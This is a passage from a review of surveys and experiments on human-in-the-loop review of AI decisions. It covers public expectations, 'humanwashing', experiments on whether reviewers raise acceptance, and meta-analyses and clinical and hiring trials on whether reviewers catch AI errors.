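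Some of the 63% who chose the genuine right may not have known about it. The survey's list also included an invented right "not to be treated by a computer", which 37% of respondents believed was real. If people who did not know the genuine right chose it at the same rate, only about 41% of respondents knew it. This is a rough estimate, because the invented right loosely resembles the genuine one, and some respondents may have had the genuine one in mind.

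People may also know that the right exists without knowing what it provides. A survey could ask whether they expect the reviewer to read the whole file, to see the AI's recommendation before forming a view, or to have the authority to change the result. It could also ask how long they think the review takes and how often the reviewer disagrees with the AI. Without such answers, the best evidence is anecdotal. One of the 21 participants in the Dutch focus groups said that "humans must be able to steer things where it really matters". That participant expected humans to have control, but a reviewer with a minute per file may not have it.

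This gap in the evidence matters for accusations of humanwashing, which means using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look good without saying what the human does. Wilson and colleagues, who modelled the word on "greenwashing", suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what the evidence for it is. If the person has no evident effect, they consider the phrase likely to be humanwashing.

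The charge combines a claim about organisations with a claim about their audience. There are good reasons to believe the claim about organisations. Vague language is easy to use, and Wilson and colleagues point out that it can bring legal advantages. The right to human intervention applies to solely automated decisions, so an organisation that can point to a person in the process may avoid having to provide it. They also cite the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. In their view, that exclusion gave companies a reason to say a system had a human in the loop without being more specific. They do not say how many organisations do this.

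Evidence for the second claim, that the phrase falsely reassures people, is indirect. The polls show that people want a human involved, so the promise of one could plausibly comfort them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) likewise observes that designers often present human-in-the-loop systems as a safeguard. It argues that the central question is whether the person subject to a decision can still understand, question and reshape it. Neither paper measured what the public believes. The British worries about overreliance count somewhat against the claim, since they suggest many people already suspect the human will defer to the machine.

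In a simple, direct test, researchers could give one group a decision letter stating that a human was in the loop, and another group the same letter with an accurate description, such as "an official spends about a minute on each case and approves nearly all of them". If the second group trusted the decision much less, that would show that the phrase gives people false reassurance. Wilson and colleagues propose surveying reviewers about how they see their role and how often they override the AI, which would show what reviewers do but not what the public assumes they do.

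### What the polls leave out

Respondents who ask for a human reviewer probably imagine an attentive one. No question quoted above describes a reviewer who has a daily quota, or one who has stopped looking for mistakes after seeing thousands of correct recommendations in a row. The theory suggests that such reviewers will be common wherever the AI is usually right. Support for human review in a poll may therefore not extend to the reviewers that organisations actually employ.

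These polls also ask about human involvement without mentioning cost or delay. If officials had spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 1.4 million advances that DWP paid in 2024–25, the reviews would have taken about 233,000 hours, or roughly 146 people working 1,600 hours a year. Taxpayers would have to fund those staff, or claimants would have to wait longer. The British question about explanations did mention a possible loss of accuracy, but not its size or who would suffer from it. Experiments that make people choose between a human and a faster or more accurate system give a better idea of how much they value the human.

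Many respondents were also judging systems they had only just heard of. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked every participant every question, so the large majority who had never heard of AI in welfare assessment still rated its benefits and risks. People who had heard of it were more likely to think the benefits outweighed the concerns, even after the researchers accounted for age, education and income. Learning about the system may have reassured them, or people who like technology may read more about it.

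*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* cites research by Langer and Landers showing that people targeted by a decision react differently from observers. Most poll respondents are observers, and national averages can hide the views of those most likely to be affected. In the British survey, 71% of Black respondents were concerned about AI in welfare assessment, compared with 59% of the public as a whole, although only 198 Black people took part. Among people on lower incomes, 68% were uncomfortable with AI decisions, compared with 63% overall.

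The samples vary in quality. The British survey used a panel recruited at random, and 62% of those invited took part. Rutgers did not select people at random, but weighted the answers to match the US population. The Dutch survey went to members of a citizens' panel, and 15% completed it. People who join such panels and answer questions about algorithms may be more interested in the subject than other people, in which case public awareness is even lower than the figures suggest.

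General concern about AI is weak evidence of what people think about human reviewers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of randomly recruited US adults, with 1,330 respondents in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in the first survey and 68% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first survey, 31% expected AI to make government services less effective over the next ten years, and 24% expected it to make them more effective. The researchers did not ask about human review, and people who want more regulation may be thinking of privacy or jobs.

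Party politics also affects the answers. In late 2024, according to Rutgers, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. Overall confidence barely moved, so the change is visible only when the results are broken down by party.

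## Experiments on whether a human reviewer makes AI decisions more acceptable

Polls record what people want from AI in general, while experiments randomly vary the description of a particular way of making decisions and compare people's reactions. Most of these experiments suggest that people find an AI decision somewhat more acceptable when a human is involved than when it is left to AI alone. The gain is often small, though, and a right of appeal seems to matter more. None of the experiments in this section measured whether the human improved the decisions.

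Most of these studies are vignette experiments, in which people judge short invented cases. In the simplest kind, one group might read that software refused a loan, while another reads that a bank employee also checked the result. Because researchers assign the versions at random, they can attribute a difference in average ratings to the employee's involvement. A conjoint experiment varies several features at once and makes people choose between options, such as a cheap automated system with a right of appeal and an expensive one with more human work and no appeal. From thousands of such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature, including cost, matters to people. Polls that never mention cost can't provide that estimate.

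### Visas and parking permits

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 UK residents in December 2019. Participants compared five pairs of systems for deciding on work visas and five for deciding on parking permits. They were randomly assigned to one of two versions of the parking task. Local officials had little discretion in the version where permits depended on location, and a large amount in the version where permits depended on need and caring responsibilities.

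In each system, an algorithm made 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision and humans made the rest. The systems also differed in the algorithm's accuracy, the cost of each application, whether applicants could appeal, and whether anyone could get information about the algorithm. The visa systems also varied in who had developed the algorithm, and the parking systems varied in whether the authority kept and shared personal data.

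The table shows how many percentage points each change added to or subtracted from the probability that people chose a system, averaged over the other features. Because people chose one system from each pair, the average probability is 50%, so a gain of 4 points is roughly the difference between 48% and 52%.

| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
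| Human share rises from none to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human share rises from none to 50% | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Human share rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Applicants lose the right of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Information about the algorithm becomes unavailable | −3 | −5 | −3 |

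More human involvement raised acceptance by 4 points for visas, the only statistically firm gain. It also appeared to raise acceptance by 3 points for parking permits when officials had little discretion. When officials had wide discretion over permits, people seemed to prefer to cap the human share at 25%, based on a 4-point gain. Both parking results pass only a loose test, which chance alone would pass one time in ten. A cap would make sense if people feared favouritism when officials judge who needs a permit, but the researchers did not ask participants for their reasons.

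Cost and accuracy mattered far more than the human share. Even a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% added 8 points in the visa task, twice the effect of a 75% human share. The human share mattered even less when participants rated the fairness of each system. In the visa task it raised the fairness score by 0.02, compared with 0.11 for 99% accuracy, and in the parking tasks it had no detectable effect.

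Horvath and colleagues expected human involvement to make up for a system's flaws, so that people would mind an inaccurate or opaque algorithm less if officials did more of the work. They found almost no evidence of this. Only one of the 66 combinations of features they tested was statistically significant at the 5% level, and about three would be expected by chance. In that one case, people minded a £100 parking permit 7 points less when officials with little discretion made 75% of the decision, perhaps because they expect human work to cost money.

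People valued the human share about as much when the algorithm was 99% accurate as when it was 80% accurate. The reviewer in the earlier worked example would raise the 80% algorithm's accuracy to 86% but lower the 99% algorithm's to about 95%. If people wanted officials mainly to catch errors, they should have wanted them much more when the algorithm was less accurate. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of a few points, but they don't suggest that acceptance depends on whether the human would improve accuracy.

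Human involvement mattered mainly to people who prefer to deal with an official in person or by phone. They chose visa systems with no human involvement 47% of the time and systems with 75% human involvement 54% of the time. People who would rather use an app were largely indifferent. Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference.

The way the human share was described may have weakened its effect. No real official makes "75% of the decision", so participants had to imagine what the work involved. Even the version with no human share mentioned an administrator who "processes the application", which may have made that version sound less automatic. Participants also had to pick one of two AI systems every time, so their choices show which system they preferred but not whether they found either acceptable.

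### Careful and passive reviewers

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, described the human's work more concretely. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through an online marketplace for paid tasks. The participants read about public decisions on where police should search people for weapons, which students a school should admit, and where to settle refugees.

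Each participant read about one of four arrangements in all three settings. In the first, a person decided without AI. In the second, the AI decided and nobody could override it. In the other two, a person had the final say over an AI assessment. One of these had a careful reviewer, who analysed every case before deciding. The other had a passive reviewer, who did so only sometimes, and the decision would "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone". The table gives the average fairness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

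| Arrangement | Policing | School admissions | Refugees | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| AI with a careful reviewer | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| AI with a passive reviewer | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| AI alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

The careful reviewer raised the overall rating by 0.56 points compared with AI alone, a fairly small effect (*r* = 0.155; by convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium). The passive reviewer raised it by only 0.20 points (*r* = 0.044). In policing and refugee settlement taken separately, the difference between a passive reviewer and AI alone could easily be due to chance.

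In these experiments, the passive reviewer comes closest to an honest description of rubber-stamping. About two-thirds of the gain in acceptance from a careful reviewer disappeared when people learned that the reviewer usually relied on the AI. An organisation that promises a human in the loop without further detail may therefore gain more acceptance than it would if people knew how its reviewers worked. The experiment cannot confirm this, because no group read that promise without a description of what the reviewer did.

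The careful reviewer also saves no labour, since someone analyses every case as thoroughly as if there were no AI. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge that this undercuts the efficiency AI is supposed to bring. They still conclude that people are fairly open to delegating some decisions, because the passive reviewer overall seemed about as fair as a person deciding alone. That conclusion fits school admissions less well, because there the passive reviewer scored clearly below the person alone.

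Participants also rated how accurate they expected each arrangement to be. The careful reviewer again scored highest (5.20), followed by the passive reviewer (5.01), the person alone (4.90) and AI alone (4.83). Expected accuracy explained a considerable part of the careful reviewer's advantage over a person alone, but the dislike of AI alone was just as strong after the researchers controlled for expected accuracy.

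People therefore seem to want a reviewer for at least two reasons. They object to an unsupervised machine even if it is accurate, and they expect a person and an AI together to make fewer mistakes. That expectation may be wrong, because a reviewer can make a good AI's decisions worse, so people may accept reviewed decisions partly because of a false belief.

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 participants to judge the decision-maker in a city's system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Some read about a fully automated system and others about one that combined a human with AI. Participants considered the combination more able and more benevolent, and an unplanned analysis suggested that they also thought it had more integrity. Neither the type of software (fixed rules or probability estimates) nor its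 use of public or non-public data had a clear effect by itself.

Participants who thought the decision-maker had more ability and integrity also found the process fairer. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that involving a human makes the process seem fairer because the decision-maker seems more capable and principled. This is plausible, but people who liked the process may have given higher ratings on every question.

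Three UK studies by Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) also found that people preferred AI in a supporting role, and that acceptance was greater when a decision was less ideologically charged. Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo reported an online experiment on nursing-care plans in Japan in a 2021 paper. According to its title, an assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop" is important for public trust.

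### When people already make the decision

When an agency's officials already make the decisions, whether people will accept a change to officials deciding with AI matters more than whether a human reviewer improves on AI alone. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) and an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers compared such arrangements for political decisions.

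The earlier experiment took place in April 2019 with 572 members of a German volunteer panel. Each participant read that EU politicians had decided the EU's annual budget, that an AI had decided it, or that an AI had proposed it and politicians had passed it. All three groups saw the same budget. Participants rated how fair, satisfactory and appropriate the process was on a five-point scale. The process combining AI and politicians scored 0.28 points higher than AI alone and did not differ detectably from politicians alone.

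Acceptance of the budget followed the same pattern. It was 0.37 points higher when politicians passed the AI's proposal than when the AI decided alone, although the money went to the same places. Human approval did not clearly raise expectations that the budget would achieve its goals. Participants also rated citizens' influence 0.26 points lower when an AI made the proposals than when politicians did everything, even though the rating for politicians alone was only 1.9 out of 5.

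Lünich and colleagues tested whether people responded differently when an AI or a citizens' council proposed sites for wind turbines. Officials had to approve the proposals in both cases. The study surveyed 1,205 German citizens in July and August 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Respondents rated the council 0.23 points higher on citizens' chances to take part, a small effect (0.12 in standardised terms). The researchers found no difference in how fair the process seemed, whether people expected it to work, or whether they accepted the decision. Presenting energy supply as a matter of national security had no detectable effect either.

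This experiment cannot show what a reviewer adds, because it had no version in which AI decided alone. It also compared the AI with a citizens' council, an unusually participatory alternative, so the AI version's lower score for participation may reflect the council's appeal more than dislike of AI. The fairness scores are more informative, because the estimated difference was only 0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.11), which makes a large difference unlikely. But participants may not have seen much difference between the two versions, since they rated the role of technology at about 3.6 out of 5 in the AI version and 3.2 in the council version.

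### A reviewer or a right of appeal

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested human review and appeals in the same experiment. Their 267 participants read that a bank had refused a loan to a fictional applicant called Kim. In one version, software handled everything; in the other, a bank employee checked the software's low-confidence decisions. The researchers also varied whether Kim could contest the refusal, whether the bank explained it, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

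The employee made no difference to perceived procedural fairness. The researchers calculated that the data were about seven times as likely if the employee had no effect as if the employee had one. The right to contest the decision had a strong effect, accounting for 14% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained, compared with less than 1% for the employee. Explanations made the bank's information seem fairer but did not detectably change how much the right to contest mattered.

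Some participants read that Kim could object and supply more information, and that the same system would then reconsider. Others read that Kim could ask a different human to make a new decision using the original information. Both options raised perceived fairness by about the same amount. For participants who had read about the fully automated bank, the first option meant that the same software would process the application again. The chance to object therefore seems to have mattered more than who heard the objection. In an unplanned analysis, however, participants considered the appeal to a human more ethical.

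The researchers' fairness score gave appeals an advantage because one of its seven questions was whether the decision could be corrected, which is almost the definition of an appeal. Appeals had by far their largest effect on that question, but they also improved ratings of whether Kim had a voice, from −1.84 to −0.81 or −0.65 on a scale from −3 to 3. Both scores are still negative, so participants thought Kim had little say even with a right to contest the decision.

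Horvath and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Losing the right of appeal lowered a system's acceptance by 9 to 12 percentage points, while human involvement raised it by at most 4. The agreement is somewhat more convincing because the two teams studied different decisions with different methods. However, Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of several appeal designs made an algorithmic decision seem fairer.

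The Dutch survey found that many people never challenge a decision. A right of appeal could therefore reassure the public while helping few of the people an AI wrongly refuses, just as a passive reviewer can make decisions more acceptable without correcting many errors.

Participants' comments suggest that they were still interested in human involvement. Whether or not they had read about the employee, 75 of the 267 asked for more of it, for example a person to handle borderline cases or an employee whom Kim could talk to. Someone who silently checks the software's least confident decisions does not meet that request. Other participants saw advantages in the software, with 47 mentioning speed and 39 mentioning freedom from human bias.

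### Why the results differ

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's careful reviewer analysed every case, whereas the bank's employee looked at only some, and participants had little reason to assume that anyone had looked at Kim's. This probably explains part of the difference in results, but frequent checking does not guarantee a benefit. According to Yurrita and colleagues, an experiment by Wang and colleagues described a human who supervised every algorithmic decision, and it found no gain in fairness either.

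The loan experiment may also have had too few participants to detect a small benefit from the bank employee. It had enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but the passive reviewer's gain over AI alone in the American experiment was only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference that small reliably would take more than 900 people in each group.

Human involvement reassures people only if they trust the kind of person involved. In the American experiment, participants considered a police officer deciding alone no fairer than an AI deciding alone, but they considered a school admissions board much fairer than an AI. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced trust in officers. They also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer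 after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had too few Black officers. However, Marcinkowski and colleagues found that university students considered an algorithm fairer and less biased than an admissions committee.

The evidence is mixed on whether people want a human most when the stakes are high. Participants in the loan experiment agreed that a house loan mattered more than a holiday loan, but involving an employee made no more difference to one than to the other. Araujo and colleagues, whom Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite, found that people judged algorithms fairer than human decision-makers when the consequences were severe. The complexity of the task may matter more than the stakes. In an experiment by Nagtegaal, public employees thought human decisions were fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithmic decisions were fairer for simple ones.

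Whether an experiment finds an effect can also depend on what it compares. In the EU budget experiment, having politicians pass an AI's proposal did better than AI alone but not better than politicians alone. According to Yurrita and colleagues' 2025 review of earlier work, Nagtegaal's participants preferred a human and an algorithm together for complex tasks only if they saw that option next to the others. Someone who receives a refusal normally sees only one process, so experiments that put two systems side by side may exaggerate how much a reviewer would matter to that person.

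### Invented refusals and real ones

Yurrita and colleagues invented Kim, a fictional applicant, partly because people tend to judge a process as fairer when it gives them what they want. This reduces the bias and makes the effect of a reviewer easier to see. But people who have lost a benefit or a loan have a personal interest in the outcome, and a study of a fictional case can't show how they would react. Their anger might overwhelm any comfort they take from a reviewer, or a fair process might matter more to them than to an observer because they need a reason to accept bad news.

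The wind-power experiment shows that people's views about an outcome can strongly influence their views about the process, even when nobody has lost anything. Each extra point of support for wind power, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.88 points more acceptance of the decision and 0.48 points more perceived fairness. Whether an AI or a citizens' council proposed the sites made no detectable difference to acceptance or perceived fairness.

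Many participants were judging decisions that would never affect them. As Horvath and colleagues note, citizens do not need a visa for their own country. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want each procedure for themselves and, separately, for the public, and the answers were similar. But imagining a police search in an online survey is very different from being stopped in the street.

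Experiments also give people better information than applicants usually get. Horvath and colleagues note that their participants saw a complete table of each system's features, which citizens may never see or look for. A real applicant may learn only that a human was involved, and may later discover that this person never opened the supporting documents. A written description also cannot reproduce the experience of being heard, which a claimant gets from a phone call or an interview. That experience matters in Tyler's theory. Half the participants in the loan experiment finished in less than eight minutes, while a real applicant may wait weeks for an answer and live with it for years.

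Ratings are also an uncertain guide to behaviour. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach defend the method by citing Hainmueller and colleagues, who found that vignette studies that make people compare several features predict real behaviour remarkably well. That finding supports conjoint experiments more strongly than studies in which people rate a single description. Even a study that accurately predicts which system people would choose does not show whether they will comply, appeal or give up when that system refuses them.

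Much of this evidence also predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, including the fieldwork for the visa, EU budget and wind-power experiments and the published results of Hermstrüwer and Langenbach. In Switzerland, support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose after that date. People who now use AI every day may value a human reviewer more or less than these participants did.

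## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

On average, people who work with an AI system's output do better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Many tested several conditions, so the pool contained 370 comparisons (effect sizes).

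Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. This puts tests with different scoring systems on one scale. On average, human-AI combinations scored lower than the better of the two partners alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is a deficit of 2.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. The combinations scored higher on average than people alone (*g* = +0.64).

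Outperforming a person who works alone is a much lower standard, because anyone can meet it by copying the answers of a more accurate AI. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this standard can be useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Even then, meeting it shows that the AI helps the person but doesn't show whether the person improves on the AI's answers.

The higher bar of beating the better partner alone is slightly too high, because the researchers used the results to identify that partner. When the human and the AI performed similarly, chance tended to inflate the score of the one they picked. An organisation has to choose before it knows the results, and Vaccaro said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that many organisations overestimate how well their existing systems work.

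### When the person is the stronger partner

Results varied widely around the average. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination did better than either (an effect of +0.46). When the AI was stronger, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54).

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference. In both, participants came from the same pool and used the same interface, with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

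| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI made 27 errors in every 100 cases, and the teams of people and AI were right in 17 more cases than the AI alone. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, or 63%. In the hotel-review task, people changed at least four of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones in every 100 cases, and more if they also corrected some errors. Yet a study that compared the hotel-review teams only with unaided people would have reported a gain of 14 percentage points.

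Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The experiments did not measure that judgment separately, so this is a hypothesis. If it is right, reviewers add the most on tasks that people already do well, which are also the tasks where an organisation had the least reason to install the AI.

The kind of task also mattered. Choosing from a fixed set of options, as a visa or loan officer does, produced losses (−0.27). Creating something, such as a text or an image, produced an average gain of 0.19, but the 34 effect sizes were too few to rule out no gain.

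In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement. The experiments still varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

These experiments ended in mid-2023 and mostly tested older kinds of AI, so the result is now partly out of date. There were already signs that it might not last. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23.

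The loss reappeared in a larger set of newer studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments involving generative AI, and had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers by October 2026. Almost none of these studies were in the earlier meta-analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The estimated loss is larger than the −0.23 reported in 2024, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so the loss may not have grown.

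Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether the person added anything. The experiments that included this measurement may also be unusual. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, and they counted gains in speed and creative quality alongside accuracy. Since they accepted only peer-reviewed papers, many of the AI models tested were probably out of date by the time of the analysis.

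Trials with physicians show a similar pattern. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested clinicians who used AI for either a first or a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues combined 52 health care studies and found that human-AI teams outperformed both the human and the AI working alone less often than expected.

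### Which errors physicians catch

To measure how many AI errors people catch, researchers have to record what people answer unaided and what they answer after seeing the AI's advice. The overall accuracy of the person and AI together does not show this.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an AI system's answers and cited sources, rated whether the sources supported the answers, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

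The AI's accuracy on its own can be calculated from the published counts. It was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher by accepting every answer.

| Physician's final answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |
| Total | 644 | 92 |

The physicians caught 34% of the AI's errors (*d* in the accuracy formula) and ended up wrong in 10% of the cases where it was right (*f*). A reviewer with those rates improves results if the AI is less than about 76% accurate and worsens them if it is more accurate than that. The rates might change with a more accurate AI, but there would be fewer errors to correct. When Chanda and colleagues ran the same system on GPT-5 instead of the weaker model that the physicians saw, it answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly.

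The experiment also measured automation bias fairly directly. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them, about a third. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the ratings at random, so a physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. Still, the result suggests that physicians looked for evidence rather than deferring blindly, and that the evidence sometimes misled them. In a separate experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy.

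Reviewers can also fail by trusting the AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their average accuracy. Rajpurkar's team concluded that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight, which the team called "automation neglect". The dermatology figures also include some automation neglect, since physicians lost more accuracy by failing to use 67 correct AI answers than they gained by catching the AI's errors.

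### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

Reviewers might be more useful as a check on discrimination, because they can object to an AI's reasons even when its predictions are accurate. Between June and August 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

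The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". For the hiring task, applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending task, each received a small loan that tripled in value, then chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI used neither characteristic.

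Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one. The professionals with AI saw a grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had contributed to it, so those using the generic AI could see that it lowered women's grades. The researchers also told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did more sums or repaid more money.

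Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without.

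Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are filtering out an AI's bias, because they may override it in the wrong cases.

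Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low adherence as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and argue that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Algorithm aversion fits the results, although participants never learned whether the AI's predictions were right and so had little reason to trust it. The claim about preferences needs more caution, because professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices no more strongly with either AI than without one.

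The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants and held small workshops with them. The professionals were generally positive about AI. They were happiest to use it for analysing data, less happy for it to guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge personal qualities, which they thought they could assess better themselves. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

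The interviews help explain why a warning about discrimination had so little effect. The experiment paid people to pick strong performers and offered no reward for treating applicants equally, much as an employer might. It did not test reviewers whose job was to find discrimination, who might do better. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should not rely on individual reviewers, and should monitor the results of human and AI decisions together.

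### When the AI is much better than the person

The AI in these experiments rarely performed much better than the people checking it, but in some areas of medicine the gap is now very large. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who had textbooks and online references. Without references, physicians managed 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). In more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

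*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a test that was closer to real diagnosis than a multiple-choice exam is. It turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters in which the physician or AI had to ask questions, order tests and decide when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model released information from the case file.

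This comparison measured how well MAI-DxO and physicians each did alone. No physician reviewed the system's diagnoses, so the comparison cannot show whether a physician would have caught the system's mistakes. If the planned hospital study follows EconoTimes' description, it will not show this either, because researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

The scores indicate how hard a reviewer's job would be. Suppose a physician who can solve 36% of the hard cases reviews an AI that solves 83%, and the two make mistakes independently. In every 100 cases, the AI makes 17 errors, and the physician would have diagnosed about six of those cases correctly. In about 53 other cases, the AI is right and the physician would have reached a different diagnosis. Even if the physician corrects all six errors, they must accept the AI's diagnosis in at least 47 of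 the 53 cases to avoid making the results worse, without knowing which cases are which.

This calculation assumes that a physician can usefully reject a wrong diagnosis only if they would have found the right one. But checking a diagnosis is sometimes easier than making one. For example, a physician might notice that the AI has proposed an infection that a test already ruled out, and order another test. On the other hand, the cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average for physicians too, and if so, they would know the answer in fewer than six.

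*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* objects to contests between physicians and AI, and argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it. That is a sensible question for a hospital that must keep a physician in charge. But outperforming physicians alone is an easier test than outperforming AI alone, and the more the AI outperforms physicians, the easier the test is to pass without the physician contributing anything.

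### Where people do add value

The strongest recent evidence in favour of human involvement comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. The model GPT-4o scored 71% by itself, and people working with it did better than either people or the model alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, scored only 39% by itself, yet people improved by an estimated 16 percentage points when they used it.

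Copying cannot explain all of this, because people also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann found that the people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. Those who were better at working out what the AI could answer gained more from using it. However, both models date from 2024, and an AI that is right nearly all the time leaves less room for such gains.

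Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation but could not ask it anything. On average, people working with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. But on every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. People with the advice gained almost entirely by accepting the AI's correct answers, and they achieved only 21–38% of the improvement that would have come from always choosing the better of the two. Their advantage held in tests on new questions for two tasks that involved judging sentiment, but not for one that involved logical reasoning.

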